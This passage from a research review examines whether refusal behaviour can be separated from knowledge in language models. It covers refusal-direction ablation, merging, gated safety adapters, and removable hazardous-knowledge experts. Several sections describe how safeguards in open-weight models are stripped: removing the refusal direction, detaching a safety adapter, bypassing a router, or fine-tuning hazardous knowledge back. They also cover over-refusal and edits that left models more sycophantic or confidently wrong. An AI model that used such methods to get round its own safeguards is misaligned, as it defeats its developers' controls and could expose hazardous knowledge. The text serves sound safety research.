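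A random direction is also a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents, so removing it should do very little. A direction for an unrelated behaviour, such as formality, would be a stronger control.

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 models, and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. The models varied widely in how much an edit aimed at refusals in one subject also removed refusals in others.

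Refusals might be easy to remove because they use so little of what a model understands. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this for moral understanding. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate in the test from 25% to zero, while the moral judgment scores with and without the edit were 0.73 and 0.75. In a separate experiment on 42 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's internal representation from one request to the other. About three quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the directions that represent moral content. Refusals seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to use much less information than moral judgments did.

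That would explain why the edit harmed OLMo-3 so little, but it may not hold for every model. In Llama, refusals seemed to draw on broad moral content. Moral judgment is also a poor substitute for the specialist knowledge a model needs to recognise a dangerous question about a virus.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, seem to lose more capability when refusal is removed. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) removed a refusal direction from four of them and tested the results on three difficult benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (reasoning puzzles). With two exceptions, the edited models scored lower, typically losing 5% to 30% of their original scores.

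Long answers may magnify small errors. If a model gets each step of a 50-step problem right 99% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 61% of the time. If an edit lowers the success rate for each step to 98.5%, the model solves the problem 47% of the time, a relative loss of 22%. On a one-step question, the same edit would lower accuracy by half a percentage point, which most tests could not detect. The small changes in MMLU after other edits might therefore be compatible with much larger losses on hard problems.

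Damage to the models' writing, rather than their reasoning, may explain some of the drop in benchmark scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. With one version of the edit, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40% of its chains of thought on harmful prompts, and some fell into endless loops or gibberish. But Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the benchmarks with a different version, which left only 4% unfinished on the same prompts.

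The size of the loss should be treated with caution because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a fall from 60% to 54% would amount to fewer than two problems. The comparison also includes only the original and edited models, with no control edit. It is good evidence that this way of removing refusals harms reasoning models, but it does not show that their reasoning depends on the refusal direction in particular.

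### A political edit that lost the facts

Frank's experiments on political censorship show the clearest loss of knowledge about one subject. Many Chinese models refuse or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Frank computed a direction for politically sensitive topics and removed it from the activations of four models.

Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but got the history wrong. It substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. The table shows how the graders classified its responses. (The published percentages do not add up to 100%.)

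| Response from Qwen3-8B | Political direction removed (96 responses) | Safety direction removed (48 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Topic lost | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal or evasion | 1% | 58% |
| Partly accurate | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank reports in the text that 72% of the responses after the political edit had the wrong event or the wrong date, but the figure in the table is 59%. The responses also come from edits of several strengths, and the strongest made the model incoherent, so a more moderate edit might have done less damage. Even so, the safety edit produced no responses with the wrong event, which suggests that the political direction carried information about the events themselves.

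The other three models, GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, never named a wrong event. Human graders rated 46.9% of their responses accurate before the political edit and 53.1% after it. Frank concludes that censorship and facts are separate in these models but entangled in Qwen3-8B.

The test was easier for the three models, however, because there was much less censorship to remove. Before any edit, they refused only 4% to 10% of the political prompts, compared with 24% for Qwen3-8B. The edit left the facts intact, but it also changed very little else. Evasive answers fell from six to four, with only 32 graded responses in each condition.

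The way Frank computed the political direction may also have caused some of the damage in Qwen3-8B. The calculation compared questions about sensitive Chinese topics with similar questions about other topics, so the resulting direction includes the topic as well as the censorship. Comparing refused virology questions with answered cooking questions would likewise produce a direction that includes virology as well as refusal. If removing the political direction erased the topic but left the information that the question was about a famous historical event, the model might well name Pearl Harbor. The same problem applies to the other three models, but in GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini the direction varied much more with the choice of prompts, so removing it may have removed less of the topic.

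Frank changed activations, not weights, so the facts about Tiananmen are still stored in Qwen3-8B and the model could use them again if the edit were removed. A permanent edit with the same effect would leave users with a model that confidently gives the wrong history.

### Side effects on tasks without refusals

An edit can also change a model's judgment while leaving its knowledge intact. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, examined this in two mixture-of-experts models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. "Abliteration" is a popular name for removing the refusal direction from a model's weights. The original and edited versions of each model received the same analyst reports on 60 Warsaw stocks and predicted whether each stock would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks.

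The original models did not refuse any of their 10,800 predictions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Yet the edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. In both families, the edited model was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks, and it was more optimistic on average in both falling and rising markets. The edited models were no better at predicting prices than the originals.

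On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited models' stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Both models also used fewer words that express doubt when asked to criticise their own predictions, although Fafuła finalised the list of such words only after collecting the data. The models still followed the required answer format every time, so a general breakdown in following instructions does not explain the changes.

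The study gives convincing evidence that these two edited models behave differently from the originals, but weaker evidence about why. It has no control edit, so it can't show whether these shifts come from removing the refusal direction or would follow from any change of similar size. Both edited models came from the same outside publisher, whose exact method is not public. Fafuła had to discard one full run because the downloaded Gemma model included an outdated template that garbled its instructions. The experiment also covers only one task, in Polish.

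*SteeringSafety* (2025) found wider side effects. Suppressing refusals changed results in nearly every area the benchmark covers, and most consistently made social behaviour worse, for example by making models more sycophantic. The one exception was GPQA, the science test, so an evaluator who checked only scientific knowledge would have missed these side effects.

### Are the losses inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether such losses are the unavoidable price of removing refusals or the result of clumsy edits. It helps to define the inherent loss as the smallest loss that any edit could cause while reducing refusals by a given amount. Then, for each edit,

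measured loss = inherent loss + avoidable loss

When a weight edit removes refusals and also damages a capability, part of the damage may be inherent to separating the two, and the rest could be avoided with a better edit. The avoidable part can't be negative, so the total damage, if carefully measured, is an upper limit on the inherent part. A damaging edit therefore can't show that refusals and the capability are inseparable, because someone may later find an edit that removes refusals and leaves the capability intact, which would show that they are separable.

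Phi4-Mini lost 22 points on MMLU after the broad edit but only about 2 after the narrow edit, so most of the loss was avoidable, at least for a slightly smaller reduction in refusals. From the broad edit alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the model's refusals and general knowledge were deeply entangled.

Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, argues that much of the damage comes from imprecise directions that mix refusal with unrelated abilities. But the evidence is how well edited models predict text, which is only a rough proxy for their knowledge of a subject.

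A more precise edit also protects only the abilities that its designer thinks to protect. Frank had adjusted the political direction to spare mathematics, coding, reasoning and writing, but Qwen3-8B still gave the wrong history. Gradient projection during training has the same weakness, because it protects only the tasks in its reference data.

The model matters too. When Wybitul and colleagues made models unlearn biology, the process did up to about four times as much damage to other subjects in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. The choice of method mattered even more, with one method doing about a hundred times less damage than another. Because the experiment removed knowledge rather than refusals, the exact ratios may not carry over. Still, the results make it implausible that the model alone, or the edit alone, determines the loss.

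The evidence suggests that most of the loss in general knowledge is avoidable. Several edits removed most refusals and lowered MMLU scores by no more than two or three points. It is still unclear whether the same is true for a single subject such as virology, because nobody has measured the loss there well enough to set a useful upper limit.

### Choosing which refusals to remove

To reduce over-refusal, a developer needs an edit that preserves both the model's knowledge and its refusal of harmful requests. Hinkley and Najafirad (2026), in *Residual Paving*, examined what limits how selectively refusals can be removed. They left the model's weights unchanged and added a small system that determines, for each prompt, whether to intervene.

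In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, refusals of the targeted prompts fell from 88.6% to 4.0%. Refusals of other harmful prompts, which were supposed to stay the same, fell from 81.6% to 65.3%, a drop of 16 refusals across 98 prompts.

The researchers then replaced the system's decisions with the correct labels and kept everything else the same. Refusals of the target prompts fell to 0.2%, and refusals of the other harmful prompts stayed at 81.6%. The main difficulty was therefore recognising which prompts to change. Using the correct labels helped in all six models they tested.

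With the correct labels, the system never intervenes on the other prompts, so it can't damage the responses to them. The result therefore doesn't show that the intervention itself was harmless, but it does suggest that better editing alone won't solve over-refusal. Developers face the same problem in training, where a model has to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

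### What a stable MMLU score can hide

Most of the evidence for clean edits comes from MMLU, which can miss serious losses in a single subject. The largest fall Hadetskyi and colleagues report is 2.8 points, averaged over 57 subjects. Three subjects could drop from 78% to the 25% expected from guessing and produce the same average fall if the other 54 didn't change.

Comparing scores subject by subject does not help much if the sample is small. Hadetskyi and colleagues used 25 questions per subject, so each question is worth four percentage points, and a five-point loss in virology would change about one answer. All three authors work for a security company that wants models for authorised hacking. A small unnoticed loss in virology would hardly matter for that purpose, but it would matter a lot to a biologist.

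Gains can also cancel losses in a model's overall score. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Llama-3.1-8B answered five more of 1,000 questions correctly after the researchers removed the refusal direction. The edit might have fixed five answers and broken none, or fixed 55 and broken 50. Safety training can make a model choose wrong answers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did under harm pressure, so an edit that reversed this effect would raise the score and could mask damage elsewhere.

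MMLU's format also hides losses. An answer can be a single letter, so the test reveals little about whether a model can still explain a mechanism, plan an experiment or reason through 50 steps. It can't detect a shift towards optimism or flattery either.

A sufficient test would need at least the following:

- **The same questions at every stage.** Researchers would test the base model, the safety-trained model and the edited model, and report how many answers each step fixed and how many it broke.
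- **Enough questions on the narrow subject.** Suppose an edit breaks 7.5% of virology answers and fixes 2.5%, for a net loss of five points. The standard error of that loss is about 6 points with 25 questions and about 1.6 points with 400. Only the larger test could reliably detect the loss.
- **Open-ended and multi-step tasks, graded for accuracy.** Counting refusals is not enough, since Qwen3-8B stopped refusing and gave false answers instead.
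- **Control edits of similar size.** These should include directions that carry some other behaviour as well as random ones.
- **Neighbouring subjects.** An edit aimed at refusals about viruses might damage immunology while leaving law and history untouched.
- **Refusals of harmful requests, in the same subject and in others.** Researchers should compare edits that reduce refusals by similar amounts, because a weaker edit will tend to look cleaner.

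None of the studies described here meets all of these conditions, though the closest meet some of them. Siu and colleagues compared two edits with similar effects on refusals but reported results only on general benchmarks. Frank graded answers about specific historical events but used few prompts and had no scores from base models.

### The safety cost of a clean edit

Nearly all of these experiments measure success by how often a model complies with harmful requests, so a clean result means that the model has lost its safeguards and kept its abilities. After the broad edit, Phi4-Mini scored about 50% on MMLU, which would make it a fairly poor assistant even for harmful purposes. After the narrow edit, it scored about 70% and had still lost most of its refusals.

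Whether refusals can be separated from knowledge matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't stop other people from editing them. If removing refusals also removed knowledge, the edited model would be less useful to an attacker, but the evidence suggests that little general knowledge is lost. Developers probably can't rely on trained refusals to keep dangerous knowledge unavailable once the weights are public.

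The edits also offer little help with over-refusal so far. A biologist, for example, wants a model that explains how viruses enter cells but refuses to help make a virus more dangerous. Removing a general refusal direction stops the model from refusing either request, and even Hinkley and Najafirad's selective system weakened refusals it was supposed to preserve.

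## Separate modules for domain skill, refusal and hazardous knowledge

Weight edits are meant to separate refusal from knowledge after training has mixed them. Developers can also keep the two in separate sets of weights, which they can combine, switch on for some prompts, or delete before release. Much of this work responds to the opposite of over-refusal, where a safety-trained model fine-tuned on medicine or finance often becomes more likely to help with harmful requests, even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

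### How much domain fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a model for a domain can make it much less safe, though the effect varies with the domain and the model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors raised its rate of unsafe responses to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, from 1.2% to 38.9%. Training on code raised the rate to 11.7%, and training on tool use to only 3.5%. After the same medical training, the rate rose from 5.9% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 3.0% to 7.0% for a small Gemma model.

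Later results are just as mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused substantially less often after training on medical exam questions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made the UltraMedical models consistently safer, but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports the smallest losses, in a study of 216 training runs in healthcare, law and finance. In the safety-trained models, compliance with harmful requests rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and by at most 10.3 points. Paramkusham also found that the program used to detect refusals missed phrases such as "I can't" when they were written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. This inflated one model's apparent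 compliance several-fold, so some reported collapses in safety may be partly due to errors of this kind.

Fine-tuning on medicine can weaken a model's refusals through conflicting gradients, just as safety training can weaken its arithmetic. Training conversations in which a doctor always answers also do not reinforce refusals.

Simple tests can miss a loss of safety after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a medical version of Llama 2 that still refused every plain harmful request in a set of 100, but an automated attack succeeded 31% of the time. For similar reasons, *SafeTune* (2026) warns against judging safety from a single benchmark.

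Chhabra and colleagues then strengthened the refusal direction in the medical model's weights. Using the direction from the original Llama 2 cut the attack's success rate to 4%, while the medical model's own direction cut it only to 25%. The medical model therefore still responded to the original refusal signal. Fine-tuning may have weakened that signal without destroying the parts of the model that act on it, which would make refusals fairly easy to restore.

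### Merging as arithmetic on weights

Merging combines the weights of two models that share an architecture and an ancestor, without further training. Let θ be a pretrained model, θ_d a version trained on a domain, and θ_a a version trained to be safe and helpful. Subtracting the pretrained weights gives a domain vector and an alignment vector:

τ_d = θ_d − θ and τ_a = θ_a − θ

The merged model is θ + τ_d + τ_a.

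Suppose a model has two parameters and starts at (1, 1). Medical training moves it to (4, 1), and safety training moves it to (1, 3). The change vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 2), and adding both to the starting point gives a merged model at (4, 3), which keeps both changes in full. If medical training had instead moved the model to (4, 0), its vector would be (3, −1) and the merged model would be at (4, 2), with only half of the safety change. Real models have billions of parameters, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no neat linear separation between safety and other abilities, so some conflict of this kind is likely.

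Farn and colleagues used an earlier and simpler form of merging. They averaged a safety-trained model's weights from before and after domain fine-tuning:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_before + λ θ_after

In the example, if fine-tuning moves a safe model from (1, 3) to (4, 1), then λ = 0.5 gives (2.5, 2), which keeps half of the medical change and undoes half of the damage. The real result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was much better than that. Its medical score rose from 0.52 to 0.57 during fine-tuning and stayed at 0.57 after merging. Merging also cut unsafe responses from 38.9% to 4.1% on the HEx-PHI benchmark and from 30.1% to 0.3% on AdvBench.

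This is possible because behaviour does not have to change in proportion to the weights. If the toy model refuses whenever its second parameter is above 1.5, and its medical skill stops improving once the first parameter reaches 2, the halfway point keeps all of the skill and all of the refusals. But the medical score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so a fluent reply with the wrong dose could still score well. The averaging method also matters, since two more elaborate methods left 23% to 24% of HEx-PHI responses unsafe.

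### Adding refusals to medical and financial models

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) added the alignment vector of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a medical and a financial expert model. They call their version MergeAlign. The table gives average scores on five tests in each domain and the share of safe responses on two safety benchmarks.

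| Model | Medicine | Red-team prompts, safe | BeaverTails, safe | Finance | Red-team prompts, safe | BeaverTails, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3 | 51.6% | 22.6% | 70.9% | 68.9% | 22.6% | 70.9% |
| Domain expert | 61.4% | 29.7% | 67.8% | 74.5% | 53.0% | 79.7% |
| Domain expert after DPO | 59.5% | 39.6% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 35.1% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 70.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
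| MergeAlign | 61.3% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.9% | 99.7% |

The merged models were about as safe as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and lost less than half a point of average domain performance. DPO did much worse, though it trained only a small part of each model on 7,000 examples.

MergeAlign added refusals here rather than restoring lost ones, because the expert models came from the pretrained Llama 3 and had never learned to refuse reliably. Both experts were safer than the pretrained model on the red-team prompts. The experiment shows that a developer can add refusals to a domain expert in three to four minutes on one processor. Neither safety benchmark measures over-refusal, so it is unclear how often the merged medical model would refuse an ordinary patient's questions.

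The averages also hide some losses. The merged financial model fell from 74.4% to 67.6% on ConvFinQA, which involves calculations with figures from financial reports, while its score on another test rose by nearly nine points. Merging made a mathematics expert model from the Qwen family both less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that reasoning is particularly sensitive to changes in the weights, and the ConvFinQA result fits that explanation.

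A merge also needs a good source of refusals. Paramkusham merged small models with safety adapters. An adapter stores a change to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, and leaves W frozen. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter of rank 8 stores about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the safety-trained models, the merge left compliance with harmful requests almost unchanged (it rose 1.3 points on average) and made one model less truthful.

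The safety data may be the cause. When Paramkusham mixed responses from the same dataset into ordinary fine-tuning, compliance rose by 9.6 points on average, so an adapter trained on such responses probably had little refusal behavior to transfer.

### A safety adapter behind a gate

A merged model applies its safety change to every prompt. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the change in an adapter and adds a gate, a small network that decides how strongly the adapter acts on each prompt:

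h′ = (W + g ΔW) h

Here h is the input to a layer, W is the frozen weight matrix and ΔW is the safety adapter. The gate takes the model's hidden states for the prompt from three layers as input and outputs g, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the original weights give 2 for one output and the adapter gives −3. With g = 0.1 the total is 1.7, close to the original model's output. With g = 0.9 it is −0.7, so the adapter dominates. The system computes g before the model starts to answer and uses the same value for the whole response.

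The training data consisted of 261,559 prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. The adapter learned only from the harmful ones, with refusals and other safe responses as targets. The gate learned from both kinds. Besides an ordinary classification loss, it had a loss for each pair of a harmful and a harmless prompt:

max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless))

If the required margin m is 0.7, and the harmful prompt scores 0.6 and the other prompt 0.5, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero only when the harmful prompt scores at least 0.7 higher than the other.

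The table compares CLEAR with two methods that apply safety training to every prompt. All three started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the same data.

| Method | Harmful completions on HarmBench | Harmless XSTest refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Adapter that is always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
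| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

The gate preserved most of the model's arithmetic ability. CLEAR scored 7.1 points higher on GSM8K than full fine-tuning and 6.7 points higher than the adapter that was always on, with almost no difference in safety.

CLEAR's MMLU score fell three points from the original model's, leaving it slightly below both alternatives. The original weights are frozen, so the score would not have changed if the gate had stayed at zero on every question. The gate must therefore have let the adapter act on at least some harmless exam questions. It may plausibly have opened by mistake on questions about virology or computer security, but this can't be determined from the published average.

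### When the gate misjudges a specialist

Suppose a virologist asks how a virus enters a cell, and the gate gives the question a score of 0.8, so the adapter acts at 80% strength. The adapter's training data included no harmless questions with helpful answers, so the model may well refuse or offer only general advice. The original weights have not changed, so the model still has the knowledge it is withholding, and a different wording might lower the score enough to get an answer.

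The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the gate gives a disguised harmful request a score of 0.1, the response comes almost entirely from the original model, which complied with nearly a third of the HarmBench requests.

Both kinds of mistake seem likely in practice. On Gemma 2 2B, CLEAR doubled the refusal rate for harmless XSTest prompts from 4.8% to 9.6%, while the rate with an always-on adapter was 4.4%. A gate can therefore make over-refusal worse than having no gate.

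The gate may distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones better in larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one rose from 0.78 in the smallest model to 0.96 in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, CLEAR left the GSM8K score unchanged and the MMLU score nearly unchanged. But harmful prompts scored only 0.24 higher on average than harmless ones, whereas a gate that switched cleanly between the two would produce a difference close to 1. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts also rose from 4.0% to 6.4%.

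None of these tests covers specialist questions in any depth. Hinkley and Najafirad found that the main obstacle to selective edits was recognising which prompts to change, and CLEAR faces the same obstacle. However, CLEAR makes the problem easier to work on because its gate has only about 664,000 parameters. A developer could presumably retrain the gate on matched pairs of harmless and harmful virology questions without changing the rest of the model.

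### Adapters that hold unsafe knowledge

In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) put harmful material, rather than refusals, into adapters. They wanted a model that could discuss a dangerous subject safely without a stock refusal. Their method, SafeMoE, is unrelated to the routing penalty of the same name.

They first trained up to 18 adapters for Mistral-7B, each on harmful answers from one category, such as cybercrime or economic crime. They then froze the adapters and trained a router on 800 safe, informative answers from GPT-4, which covered only four of the categories. In each layer and for each token, the router selects two adapters and adds their outputs to that of the original model:

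h = W x + Σ w_i B_i A_i x, summed over the two chosen adapters i

The router contributes only the weights w_i, which determine how the adapters are combined, so it cannot store facts about cybercrime or any other subject.

GPT-4o judged 17.4% of the original model's responses to harmful prompts to be safe, compared with 90.8% for the version with 18 adapters. The average informativeness of the safe responses rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10. The adapted model refused only 1.9% of harmless prompts chosen because they tend to provoke refusals, compared with 1.3% for the original, which had few safeguards.

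Two controls help explain the result. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained the adapters on a fixed refusal message, the model was almost perfectly safe but scored only 5.2 for informativeness, so the content of the adapters matters. Adapters trained on 8,000 safe answers scored 8.2 for informativeness and gave safe responses about 88% of the time in the four categories tested, compared with about 83% for adapters trained on harmful answers. Harmful data is therefore useful mainly because it is easier to obtain. With only 800 safe answers, the safe adapters' rate of safe responses fell to 73%.

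The method separates subjects from one another more than it separates safe from unsafe knowledge. Every adapter learned from harmful answers, so safety depends on the router. When the researchers let the router choose once per response, from the last token of the prompt, the model became unsafe again. The method also lowered performance on MMLU and GSM8K, a problem the researchers leave for future work. They acknowledge that the harmful knowledge remains intact if someone bypasses the router, and they rely on restricted release as the main safeguard.

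### Hazardous knowledge in removable experts

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights needs them to contain no hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, which moves such knowledge into extra experts in a mixture-of-experts model and deletes those experts before release.

REX begins by measuring how often the router selects each expert i on hazardous text and on general text:

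Δ_i = f_i(hazardous) − f_i(general)

An expert that runs on 30% of hazardous tokens and 25% of general tokens has a difference of 5 percentage points. Another that runs on 12% and 2% has a difference of 10 points, so REX ranks it higher even though it runs less often. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences and weakens the originals.

Training then continues on both kinds of text. General text passes through and updates only the original experts. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to them. Finally, the developer deletes the copies.

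Some hazardous knowledge remains in the other weights, so REX's last step lightly applies an older unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps those for general text close to their original values.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5, a model with 256 experts per layer. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the WMDP-Bio score after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

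| Version | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| REX without the RMU cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% | not reported |
| REX | 32.4% | 77.2% | 42.8% |

Before fine-tuning, REX is not clearly better than RMU. It removed about 12 more points of hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU by 5 points, while RMU caused no measurable drop. Deletion lowered WMDP-Bio by 20 points, and the cleanup lowered it by a further 30. Jin and colleagues report an MMLU change of less than 3 points, but they compare the final model with a version that still has the extra experts and had already lost 2.3 points.

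The best evidence for separation is that restoring the removed experts, with no other change, raised the WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 80.8%. A developer could therefore give verified researchers the full model and publish the reduced one.

Another test, on a second model called Intern-S2, is weaker evidence than it looks. Deleting the copied experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 15 points, while deleting the same number of random experts hardly changed it. But the model routed most hazardous text to the copies, and it would route very little to random experts. A fairer control would delete experts that receive as much of that text as the copies do.

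### What REX does to harmless biology

Performance drops most on harmless biology questions. Jin and colleagues split MMLU into the ten biology and health subjects and all other subjects, and compared each model before and after REX.

| Model | Biology and health | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% to 66.9% | 81.7% to 79.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% to 68.2% | 84.4% to 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% to 59.8% | 73.1% to 70.3% |

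The biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but account for 57% to 75% of the total loss. The loss was also concentrated in related subjects when REX removed knowledge of cyberattacks. Qwen3.5's score on four computer-science subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5%, but its overall MMLU score fell by less than two points because those subjects make up only 3% of the questions.

The way REX chooses experts helps to explain this. It compares a biosecurity corpus with general educational text, so experts that serve biology in general will show large differences between the two, whether or not they hold hazardous knowledge. In the Qwen3.5 biology run, the copied experts remained near-exact copies of experts the model already used for biology throughout training, and deleting them removed both harmless and hazardous knowledge. Adding harmless biology to the general text might reduce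 the loss of harmless knowledge.

RMU sometimes lowered scores in these subjects too. On Intern-S2, the cleanup without any deletion left biology and health at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% for REX. But on Gemma 4, RMU lowered them to 60.4%, about the same as REX. The amount of harmless knowledge lost therefore depends on the model as well as the method, as Wybitul and colleagues found for unlearning.

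### Whether the knowledge comes back

REX has its clearest advantage after fine-tuning. RMU's WMDP-Bio score returned almost to that of the original model, although the fine-tuning data contained no life science, so RMU had evidently suppressed the knowledge without removing it. REX's score rose by only about 10 points.

But the 42.8% figure depends on a step that outsiders cannot take. The developer put the extra experts back before fine-tuning, so that the router would send related material to them, and deleted them again afterwards. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced Qwen3.5 directly, as someone who downloads it would, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. That is still well below RMU's 78.3%, but ordinary fine-tuning had restored more than half of what REX removed.

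Fine-tuning the model on biology would probably restore even more hazardous knowledge. This applies even to a biologist who only wants to recover the 20 points lost in harmless subjects, because the new training text could also bring back related hazardous knowledge.

### Comparing the designs

The four designs protect different things, so a developer's choice should depend on who will hold the weights.

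| Design | What it separates | Main cost | What someone with the weights can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeAlign | Domain and safety changes before the merge, but nothing afterwards | Uneven losses within a domain, and failure on mathematics | Refusals, through further fine-tuning or weight edits |
| CLEAR | Added safety behaviour from the frozen original model | Mistakes by the gate, and an extra pass over each prompt | All of the added safety, by detaching the adapter |
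| Adapters with unsafe knowledge | Categories of harm from one another | Lower MMLU and GSM8K scores, and many adapters to store | The safe routing, which exposes harmful knowledge |
| REX | Hazardous knowledge, and much of the related harmless knowledge, from the rest | About 20 points in harmless biology | Part of the removal, through fine-tuning |

CLEAR's failures are the easiest to accept in a hosted model. If the gate misclassifies a question, the model refuses or answers vaguely, but it keeps the knowledge and the developer can correct the gate. Keeping the adapter separate offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can detach it.

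REX is the only one of the four designs that withholds any knowledge from someone who has the weights. As a result, a virologist who uses the public version gets a model that knows less about viruses. The virologist could also still face refusals, because REX does not make a model better at telling harmless questions from harmful ones.
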